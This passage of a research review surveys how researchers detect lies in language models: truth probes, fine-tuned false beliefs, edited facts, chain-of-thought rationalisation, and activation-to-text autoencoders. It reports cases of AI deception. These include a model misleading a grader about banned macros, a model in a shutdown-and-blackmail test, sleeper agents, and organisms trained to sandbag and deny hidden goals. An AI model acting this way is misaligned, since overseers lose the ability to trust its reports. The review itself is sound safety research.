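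*The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception in written reasoning, uses a further control. The researchers copy activations into the selected heads from honest runs and, separately, from unrelated deceptive runs. If both patches suppress the deception equally well, the intervention may be working only by disrupting the model's computation.

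## Models trained to give false answers

When an instruction or a user's opinion in the prompt causes a false answer, researchers can delete that text and see whether the true answer returns. Training can also cause a false answer by changing the model's weights, which leaves nothing obvious to delete. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model (continues its training on a small specialised dataset) until it names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The false answer could come from a late override, a changed computation, a changed belief or a conditioned response.

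Many studies of this kind use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights. For each selected weight matrix, LoRA trains two much thinner matrices and adds their product to the original. At rank 8, it trains about 65,000 numbers for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix instead of all 16.8 million entries.

### A keyword that triggers mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a sum counts as correct under Bob's rule only if its first digit is one too high.

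The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and measured their AUROC for the true answer on Bob's. They compared each method with a ceiling, the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers to Alice's prompts, and a floor, the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the two. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it still recovered 75%. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

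These models had clearly kept their knowledge, so their beliefs had not changed. LoRA's small updates don't explain this, because updating all the weights lowered the best method's recovery only from 76% to 69%. It is less clear whether the models were lying. In at least four of the 12 sets, the question begins "Does Bob think that...", so a false answer could be an accurate report of Bob's opinion.

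The probes transferred best in the middle layers. In later layers, their predictions sometimes matched Bob's wrong answers, which looks like a late override. However, the truth could still be decoded from the last layer, where a probe trained on correct labels for Bob's own prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains how a truth probe's answers can reverse while the truth remains readable from the model's activations. Each prompt contained a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model was rewarded for telling an ally the bit and telling a rival the opposite. After training, Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals on every test trial. At the last layer, a truth probe trained only on ally prompts scored 0.006 on rival prompts, but one trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000.

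The ally-only probe had the same weakness as Kumarappan and Mujoo's, since its training examples did not distinguish the truth from the expected answer. On rival prompts the two are opposites, so a score of 0.006 for truth is also a score of 0.994 for the expected answer. As with the quirky models, probes trained on honest prompts worked in earlier layers and reversed in later ones.

Two other models in the experiment learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so the answer was false about half the time. A researcher who looked only at the overall rate of false answers could mistake this for occasional lying. Probes could still read the true bit in both models.

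Jayabahu put the bit in the prompt, so the probes may have detected a copy of the input. When the models had to infer the bit, none deceived reliably. The quirky models are therefore better evidence about knowledge stored in the weights, even though Jayabahu separates truth from the expected answer more carefully.

### Why early differences can mislead

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One version learned correct answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the other learned plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari then used a probe to distinguish the two versions by their activations, averaged over all the tokens in a text. The probe did so perfectly by layer 1, 2 or 3 in four of the five models. In the smallest, Pythia-1.4B, it came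 close to a perfect score only at layer 23.

A control experiment undermines these results as evidence that training on false answers changes a model's reasoning from the start. Zolfaghari trained two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to right and wrong answers. A probe could tell these versions apart almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards.

LoRA can change activations in the first layers regardless of the training data. Suppose it shifts them by 0.1 along a direction in which they normally vary by only 0.01. A probe could then perfectly separate activations from before and after training. But if that direction has no effect on later layers, the margin between "Canberra" and "Sydney" stays the same. The model might still compute "Canberra" as before and replace it only near the end.

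Unrelated training left a mark in a different direction from the one that separated right-answer and wrong-answer models, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05. Zolfaghari takes this as some evidence that the two signals are distinct. However, each pair of training runs may leave its mark in a different direction, so both signals could still be marks of the same kind. The texts also differed between the two conditions. Probes already scored between 0.73 and 0.84 on the models before any fine-tuning, which would be impossible if each model had been given identical texts in both conditions.

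The probe's score fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded versions of the questions, although in four models it stayed above 0.99 on questions from MMLU. A signal about right and wrong answers should persist when the wording changes. But the models in the rewording test may have had different LoRA settings, because the original computing environment was lost, which could explain part of the drop.

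Steering did not settle whether the direction affects the answers. Zolfaghari added the direction to the right-answer models at several strengths, with 60 questions for each. The error rate did not rise steadily with strength, and stronger steering often made the models repeat fragments of text. The largest change, 25 percentage points, was in the Llama model, where most of the outputs Zolfaghari inspected were repeated fragments. A better test of depth would be to apply the wrong-answer training to only the early or only the late layers and check which models still gave false answers.

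Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the traces training leaves in a model's activations can reveal the subject of the training. They studied 33 model organisms (models deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour), 20 of which had learned false facts. For each one, they subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then averaged the differences. For a model trained on false claims about baking, the average difference decoded to words such as "Culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model write about cakes.

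An AI agent that could see these traces identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the traces. If every training document is about baking, a constant push towards baking helps the model predict all of them. When they removed this push, the models they tested became worse at predicting their training documents.

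A lie detector that works on such a model may therefore be responding to the topic of the model's training rather than to the falsehood. A second model trained on true statements about the same topic would be a useful control. Mixing ordinary text into the training data also weakens the traces, and the agent usually failed when the two were mixed in equal amounts. In one small Llama model, however, the mixing also weakened the false belief. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so results from narrowly trained models may not apply to falsehoods a model learns in ordinary training.

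### Edited facts that return

Some methods change a single fact by editing a weight matrix, which they treat as a store of associations, to alter what a subject is linked to. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared six editing methods with ordinary fine-tuning and found that the old fact often comes back. After one edit, a Llama model completed "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump" instead of "Joe Biden". When they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same words, the model went back to "Joe Biden".

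Xie and colleagues call an edit superficial if the model can still be prompted to give its old answer. When they placed a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the prompt, the old answer returned in 70% of cases with the editing method PMET, 73% with AlphaEdit and 49% with ordinary fine-tuning. These rates overstate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which the old answer had come back.

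They attribute the problem to two parts of the network. In early layers, at the last token of the subject, the added text weakened the new answer, but the old answer didn't overtake it there. In later layers, certain attention heads carried the old answer to the answer position. Setting these heads to zero in a Llama model edited with the ROME method lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36%, but raised the new answer's only from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely on average, so the heads explain only part of the reversal.

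The pattern resembles a late override in reverse, with the original answer displacing the trained one near the end. A simpler possibility is that the late heads are copying the old answer from the prompt, since each type of added text mentions it, rather than retrieving it from the weights. Halawi and colleagues found heads that copy labels in a similar way. Researchers could test this by adding text about a third person and checking whether the model gives that person's name just as often. Without such a test, the experiment shows that edits are fragile but not that the old knowledge survived them.

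### Beliefs implanted through documents

Slocum and colleagues tested synthetic document fine-tuning, which aims to change the belief itself. A language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the false claim is true. The researchers fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared the results with those of AlphaEdit and a persuasive system prompt.

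Both document training and prompting led the model to use the claims in related tasks, but direct editing with AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one part of a claim without the rest. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it works best on single-sentence facts, and the researchers had to split each detailed story into many such sentences.

The document-trained model mostly kept the false claim when told that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, while the prompted model often gave it up. In a test on Qwen3-32B, reasoning longer before answering had little effect on beliefs implanted through documents. Claims that contradicted basic science or history were much more fragile.

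Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on many kinds of document, but they applied the claim less often to indirect questions. Direct questions alone therefore can't distinguish a belief from a learned reply. The size of the update can't distinguish them either, because even rank-1 LoRA, the lowest rank possible, implanted beliefs after ten passes through the documents.

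For most of the claims, a standard truth probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. But it did the same for prompted models, which readily dropped the claims. A truth probe can therefore give the same result for a temporary change caused by the prompt as for a lasting belief.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, implanting 20 false and 20 true claims in one model. They trained probes to mark the implanted falsehoods as false and tested each probe on a claim left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events, finding no linear sign of falsehood in these plausible claims. Detecting a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may have picked up quirks of the synthetic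 documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used the Jacobian lens to look for internal signs of disbelief. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's readings from the middle layers while a model processed text that relied on a false claim. In the original Qwen3-8B, these words appeared far more often than when there was no false claim. In a model trained on documents about the claim, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts.

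The trained model still showed the warning words for other false claims, so the training had not simply made the lens's output unreadable. The absence of these words from its trained false answers is consistent with a changed belief, although the lens could miss disbelief that takes another form.

Training on documents about a single false fact also made models worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models whether things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as "orrenite". Some of the models' apparent belief in the false fact may therefore come from a greater tendency to treat anything as real.

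They also trained one model to accept any claim in a marked part of the prompt, using documents about thousands of different false facts. With ten thousand facts in training, the model acted on new false claims in 86% of simple tests, compared with 9% for the original model, and the lens showed almost no warning words. It also used the claims in estimates that required several steps, so it did more than give a fixed reply. But its acceptance depends on the prompt, so its belief has not changed in the strict sense. The result is closest to a changed computation with no visible sign of falsehood, although Sutradhar and Roger did not track the true and false answers through the layers.

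Smith and colleagues caution that implanted beliefs may be role-play or depend on context, and that checking whether a model holds them is as hard as checking for any other belief. This matters for testing lie detectors on such models, because researchers must first establish which statements the model believes.

### One falsehood, two kinds of training data

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found that models can learn to state a falsehood while still favouring the truth on another measure. The study used LoRA to train Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, with five degrees of wrongness. A mildly wrong trivia answer might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

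The trained models also gave wrong answers to questions that were not in the training data, so they had learned a general habit and not just a list of false facts. When given answers to choose from, however, they still assigned more probability to the true one. But after the training, a truth probe was less able to distinguish the kind of wrong answer used in training from the truth. Whether the training appeared to have altered the models' knowledge therefore depended on the measure.

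The less the original model believed the training answers, the more often the trained model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned replies to unrelated questions. In arithmetic, the rate rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the most extreme. Extreme errors differ from mild ones in other ways, so this comparison can't show that disbelief was the cause.

A second experiment held the false fact constant. For each of 12 facts, the researchers created two sets of training answers that asserted the same falsehood. To produce one set, they told a model to assert it and never admit that it was false. To produce the other, they gave the model a coherent story in which it was true. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers. They then measured how far the true fact still outranked the false one:

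$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\bar s_{\text{true}} - \bar s_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average truth-probe score for statements of each version, and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation of the scores for unrelated prompts. A positive value means the probe still scores the true fact higher.

Training on answers from the coherent story pushed the measure of original belief below zero in most models, while training on answers from the bare instruction left more of that belief in place. Training on the story answers also produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among the models trained on instructed answers, those that kept more of the original belief tended to be more misaligned (a correlation of 0.96, excluding an unusual result for a fact about Pluto).

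Two models can therefore state the same falsehood but retain different amounts of the original knowledge. But the evidence for this comes from a truth probe, and Slocum and colleagues found that such a probe also labels as true claims that a model abandons under pressure. Challenging both sets of models in conversation would show whether those trained on the story had really lost the true fact.

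## Falsehoods in models that reason in writing

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they reply. Each token of this text becomes input for the tokens that follow. By the time a model reaches the answer position, which may come after hundreds of tokens of reasoning, it has done most of the work on the answer.

When a model reasons in writing, a false answer can arise in two ways that the toy model leaves out. The model may conclude in its reasoning that the capital is Canberra and then answer "Sydney", so the override happens between the reasoning and the reply. Or the user's insistence may distort the reasoning sentence by sentence until the model concludes that the capital is Sydney. A logit lens at the answer position could show "Sydney" leading in both cases, but it would not show that the model had already written down the right city in the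 first case or was only copying its own conclusion in the second.

Models sometimes give replies that don't follow from their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, repeatedly gave wrong answers such as 48 to a maths problem, although its own written calculations kept producing 24. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier guess that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers attached. If so, a memorised answer overrode the calculation, and the model was not trying to deceive. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes replies that follow an early commitment and ignore reasoning that is often locally sound, although its evidence from activations is preliminary. Some model organisms also reason openly about a secret and then deny knowing it.

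*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models recommended deception less often when they first reasoned in writing, and that the effect was larger when they reasoned for longer. But the reasoning did not always reliably predict the recommendation that followed.

### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a case in which a hint changed the reasoning itself. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model cannot compute this cosine, at least not directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and gotten 4. In its written solution, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which produces the user's answer when multiplied by 5.

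To find out where 0.8 came from, the researchers built a replacement for the model's MLPs out of units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. The graph suggested the following pathway:

1. Features for "5" became active, drawing on both the question and the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5".
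2. These activated features for dividing by 5.
3. The division features combined with features for the hinted "4" to activate features representing 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.
4. Those features promoted the digit 8 in the model's next output.

The model had worked backwards from the hint to the intermediate step it needed. Since the graph describes a replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the pathway in the original model by suppressing each group of features. This weakened the features further along the pathway, and suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model's written reasoning ended at the new answer. A similar problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model could compute, and there it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

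The hint changed the model's reasoning rather than overriding its answer, because the model had no true answer for later layers to replace. The hint took effect before the model wrote any value for the cosine. Once 0.8 was in the text, the final answer followed by correct multiplication, so a layer-by-layer reading of the last step would find nothing wrong. This isn't quite a changed computation either, since the model did not have the right value to begin with.

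The true cosine is about 0.76, so 0.8 happens to be close. The falsehood is presenting the number as the result of a calculation. With a hint of 2, the same method would give 0.4.

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model used the hint. They already had a clear guess about what they would find, which an investigator looking for unknown falsehoods would not have.

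### When the answer becomes readable

If a model settles on an answer early, its activations may reveal the answer before the text does. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions with two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At points throughout the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, made the model answer immediately, and gave only the text so far to a monitor, which was another language model.

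On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, well before the monitor could identify an answer. Asked about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in one option had been above 90% since the end of the prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

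Boppana and colleagues also compared how quickly the probe and the monitor gained accuracy as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS they differed by 0.435 and 0.227. The written reasoning therefore tracked the internal state more closely on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, especially in DeepSeek-R1.

Ordinary linear probes on a single token performed near chance. The successful probes pooled activations from all the tokens so far, which supports the concern that probing one token can miss an answer the model is already likely to give. These probes predicted the model's final answer whether it was true or false, so an early answer isn't evidence of a lie. On an easy question, the model may be able to answer without written reasoning. The text then misrepresents how the model arrived at its answer, but the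 answer may still be correct.

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether a model's early answer can shape its reasoning. The study used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and questions with two possible answers. Probes on the last token before the reasoning predicted the model's final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most.

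They then took questions the model had answered correctly and steered its activations towards the opposite answer while it wrote. This flipped more than half of the answers. Strong steering in a random direction also pushed error rates towards the 50% expected from guessing, but steering along the probe's direction was always more effective.

The resulting errors took two forms. Sometimes the model invented false premises that supported the wrong answer, so the reasoning itself had changed. At other times it stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow, which resembles an override between the reasoning and the reply. But Cox and colleagues steered every token after the prompt, including those in which the model stated its answer. The second kind of error could therefore come from steering the answer tokens, and does not necessarily show that an early commitment persisted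 through the reasoning.

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), steering changed a model's decision about whether to use a tool in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

A probe may also detect what influenced an answer at some points in the reasoning but not at others. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models questions with a hint favouring one option, and kept the cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint. In one test on Qwen3-8B, a probe at layer 20 identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell towards chance (25%) in the middle and rose again to 95% near the end. A researcher who probed only a token from the middle could conclude that the model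 had discarded the hint.

In Qwen and Gemma, probes could identify the hinted option at the end of the reasoning even when the model chose a different one. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore trained other probes to separate answers that the hint had changed from answers that would have matched it anyway. These probes did about as well before any reasoning as a monitor that read the full text, and they did better than the monitor at the end. A failure to mention a hint is an imperfect measure of misleading reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that tests based on hints exaggerate how unfaithful written reasoning is.

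### Whether later reasoning changes the answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which further reasoning stops affecting the answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer. If $p_i$ is the probability of the model's preferred answer after $i$ sentences, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

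$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer usually emerged suddenly. Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after only 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The later text often included rechecking and expressions of doubt, but the model's confidence in its answer stayed high.

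The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they removed the later text and changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, it kept its answer in 61%. When they changed half the numbers instead, it kept its answer in 72% of runs for changes after the boundary and 27% for changes before it.

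Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little to no influence. However, heavily corrupting that text changed the answer in 28% of runs, even though the derivation before it remained intact. Reasoning that normally only confirms an answer can evidently still alter it. The study also covered only cases in which the reasoning had greatly increased the model's confidence and the model could not answer correctly without it, so the boundary describes useful reasoning better than reasoning that rationalises an answer chosen at the start.

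Probes can also place the decision too early by detecting a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate with 96.6% accuracy. At the same position, a probe trained to predict the final answer was 22.1% accurate, close to the chance level of 18.6%. Its accuracy reached 85.7% one token before the model wrote the answer in its conclusion.

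Suppose a probe finds "Canberra" halfway through reasoning that ends with "Sydney". The model may have favoured Canberra and then abandoned it, or it may just have been about to name Canberra as an option. Han and colleagues did not always find this problem. In Qwen3-8B, with a different task and a probe that read all the reasoning so far, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate the model would name.

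A related difficulty is that a model can carry information about an answer before it would give that answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared what probes could detect during written arithmetic with the answer the model would give if stopped at that point. The model usually settled on the correct answer only near the end. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, hardly better than a prediction from the text alone, and 0.976 at the end. But a probe at the end may only be detecting what the model has already written.

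The same caution applies to an apparent change of judgement in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), which asked models to evaluate solutions, including some that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. When such a solution fooled a model, the score from a probe for valid reasoning started near 0.5 and climbed above 0.8 just before the verdict. It looks as if the computation changed over many tokens and the correct judgement was never clearly ahead. But the researchers had selected cases that ended in the verdict "valid", so some of the rise could reflect the model preparing to write that word.

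### Putting activations into words

Unlike a probe, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no property chosen in advance, because it describes an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs from two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a short explanation of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to recreate the activation. If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat h$ the recreated one, training minimises the average of

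$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model, then trained the two together. The reconstructor learned to recreate activations from the verbalizer's explanations, while reinforcement learning rewarded the verbalizer for explanations that made this easier. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text.

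Each reconstruction is scored by the fraction of variance it explains, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The initial training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic used an NLA when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use for blackmail. In one run, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing to suggest that it suspected a test. But the NLA's explanations included the statement "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

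Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, there were signs that the model was aware of being tested, although it never mentioned this. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations. The researchers read explanations of 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any explanation referred to an evaluation. If one explanation in 200 did so by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, mistakes alone would produce a rate of 22%. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such mistakes are generally rarer than that, but they could be more common on text that resembles a test.

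No one can observe directly whether the model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed as expected in three comparisons:

- The readings showed awareness more often on many evaluations than in ordinary use.
- Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the readings, and steering it away lowered them.
- Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise.

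The first and third comparisons can't fully distinguish a belief about being tested from a description of text that looks like a test. Steering avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same, but the verbalizer may partly be describing the vector that the researchers added. The researchers conclude that the readings can detect unspoken awareness but do not measure how strong it is. On the blackmail test, the readings flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did. Even readings from tokens next to an open statement of suspicion showed no sign of it.

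NLAs have also helped to interpret false reports. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and it referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph provided independent evidence for the early calculation, but not for this interpretation of the model's intent.

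Another case came closer to a deliberate lie. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then added a line to its script saying it had used none. The NLA described this line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

An explanation can still be wrong. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a rabbit, the NLA's explanation wrongly included "Wearing my white jacket" as a phrase from the prompt. The researchers found that explanations were more reliable about general themes than about details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more often true. But they could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model believed.

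Training does not rule out such errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training compares each reconstruction with one activation and does not require the explanation to exclude other accounts of that activation. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer something that the original model had not. In addition, an NLA reads only one layer. In a model organism with a hidden motive, an NLA just before the middle of the network revealed the motive, while one two-thirds of the way through showed only some of the resulting behaviours. A belief that is missing from one layer's explanation may therefore be present at another layer, and a single NLA cannot show which layers replaced a true answer.

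A further objection is that a verbalizer may reconstruct the surrounding text and comment on it, without revealing anything the model has left unwritten. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence against this. It applied existing verbalizers to twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it. The explanations contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions. However, the verbalizers might have guessed the word from the hints. Researchers could check this by giving the same hints to a model without this training and seeing whether the explanations still contained the word.

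## Tests of lie detectors on prompted and trained lies

Prompted lies may seem shallower than trained lies because researchers can delete an instruction to lie but not the effects of training. If they are shallower, and a shallow lie leaves the true answer readable for much of the model's computation, lie detectors should work better on prompted lies. The most thorough comparison so far found that they do, by a large margin, but one of its control experiments and a later study make it hard to attribute the difference to depth.

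### The Apollo probe and its false alarms

Many tests start from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to Cooney and colleagues, who call it the Apollo probe, its developers paired statements of fact with prompts that call for honesty or deception. They then cut the last five words from each statement and trained a linear classifier on the activations at the last five remaining tokens. The cut often removes the words that make a statement true or false, so the classifier probably learns more about whether the model is set to deceive than about whether a particular claim is false.

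The probe averages its scores over the tokens of a new reply and flags the reply if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold is supposed to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the averages for whole replies. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test.

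When lies are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged replies are honest. If 100 of 100,000 replies were lies, the corrected probe would catch about 73 of them but would also flag 999 honest replies, so only about one flagged reply in 15 would be a lie.

The same approach can do worse than chance on other prompted lies. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and Arora (2026) trained a probe with the original prompts and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. On questions about known facts, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, meaning it scored honest statements as more deceptive than lies more often than not. They found that benchmarks contain very different kinds of deception, which makes a universal probe hard to build.

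*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers both prompted and trained lies. In many of its settings, the Apollo probe and another established detector had a balanced accuracy near chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it correctly passes, so guessing gives 0.5. Some of the failures may come from the benchmark's labels. In one setting, a model counts as lying if it answers a question about hazardous knowledge correctly under harmless wordings but wrongly under a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check this setting's samples from Llama 3.3 70B, and the second model disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the supposed lies. If Llama's answers in those cases were true, a perfect detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

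In an early test on trained misbehaviour, Anthropic researchers in 2024 applied linear probes to "sleeper agents", models trained to behave dangerously when a trigger appears. They built the probes from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no". The probes predicted when the models would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, although nothing in the pairs referred to the trigger or the behaviour. This does not show that the probes can detect lies, because they could succeed by picking up the internal state that the trigger produces, even if the model did not represent anything it said as false.

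### Establishing that a trained model is lying

Researchers need examples of lies to test a lie detector, but a model trained to say false things may not be lying. Smith and colleagues point out that identifying these examples is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can expose in at least one setting, and these may be easier to detect than the lies that matter most.

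Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. In three of the families, the makers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Many of the organisms are also built on Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Without special training, it admitted to hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to questions about them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. If a model often misreports its own behaviour, both its denials and its confessions may be mistakes.

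*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model trained to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny doing so. The model admits the habit when given a password, and FAR.AI takes this as a reason to say that it knows its hidden goal. The confession is better evidence of what the model believes than its behaviour alone, but a model could also learn to confess as a fixed reply to the password.

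Cooney and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried to address the problem by building 13 model organisms that reason in writing. For each one, they wrote a prompt describing a hidden behaviour and how to deny it, then generated about 2,000 questions and collected a Qwen model's answers under that prompt. Another model lightly edited the answers for consistency. The researchers then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the Qwen model on the edited answers, including the reasoning. They trained each of seven hidden behaviours into two models with 27 billion parameters, but excluded one of the 14 combinations because it didn't lie consistently enough.

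One organism secretly assumes every user is a woman. When the user asks for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", it uses the feminine "contente". When the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it reasons that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender. A second organism assumes every user is a man, and a third deliberately does badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The other behaviours are inventing citations on AI safety, giving uncritical praise to users who appear to be Anthropic researchers, promoting itself over rival assistants, and steering users away from requests that could harm animals.

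Cooney and colleagues checked for the hidden belief mainly by reading the models' written reasoning, and discarded any answer whose reasoning gave no clear sign of it. But they had trained the models on such reasoning, so the models might have been reciting it without holding the belief. They therefore also gave six of the organisms new tasks that involved the belief without asking about it. Those with a gender secret assumed the trained gender in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6, compared with 49% for a similar organism from *Liars' Bench*. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, such as an interview puzzle that disguised the calculation in words.

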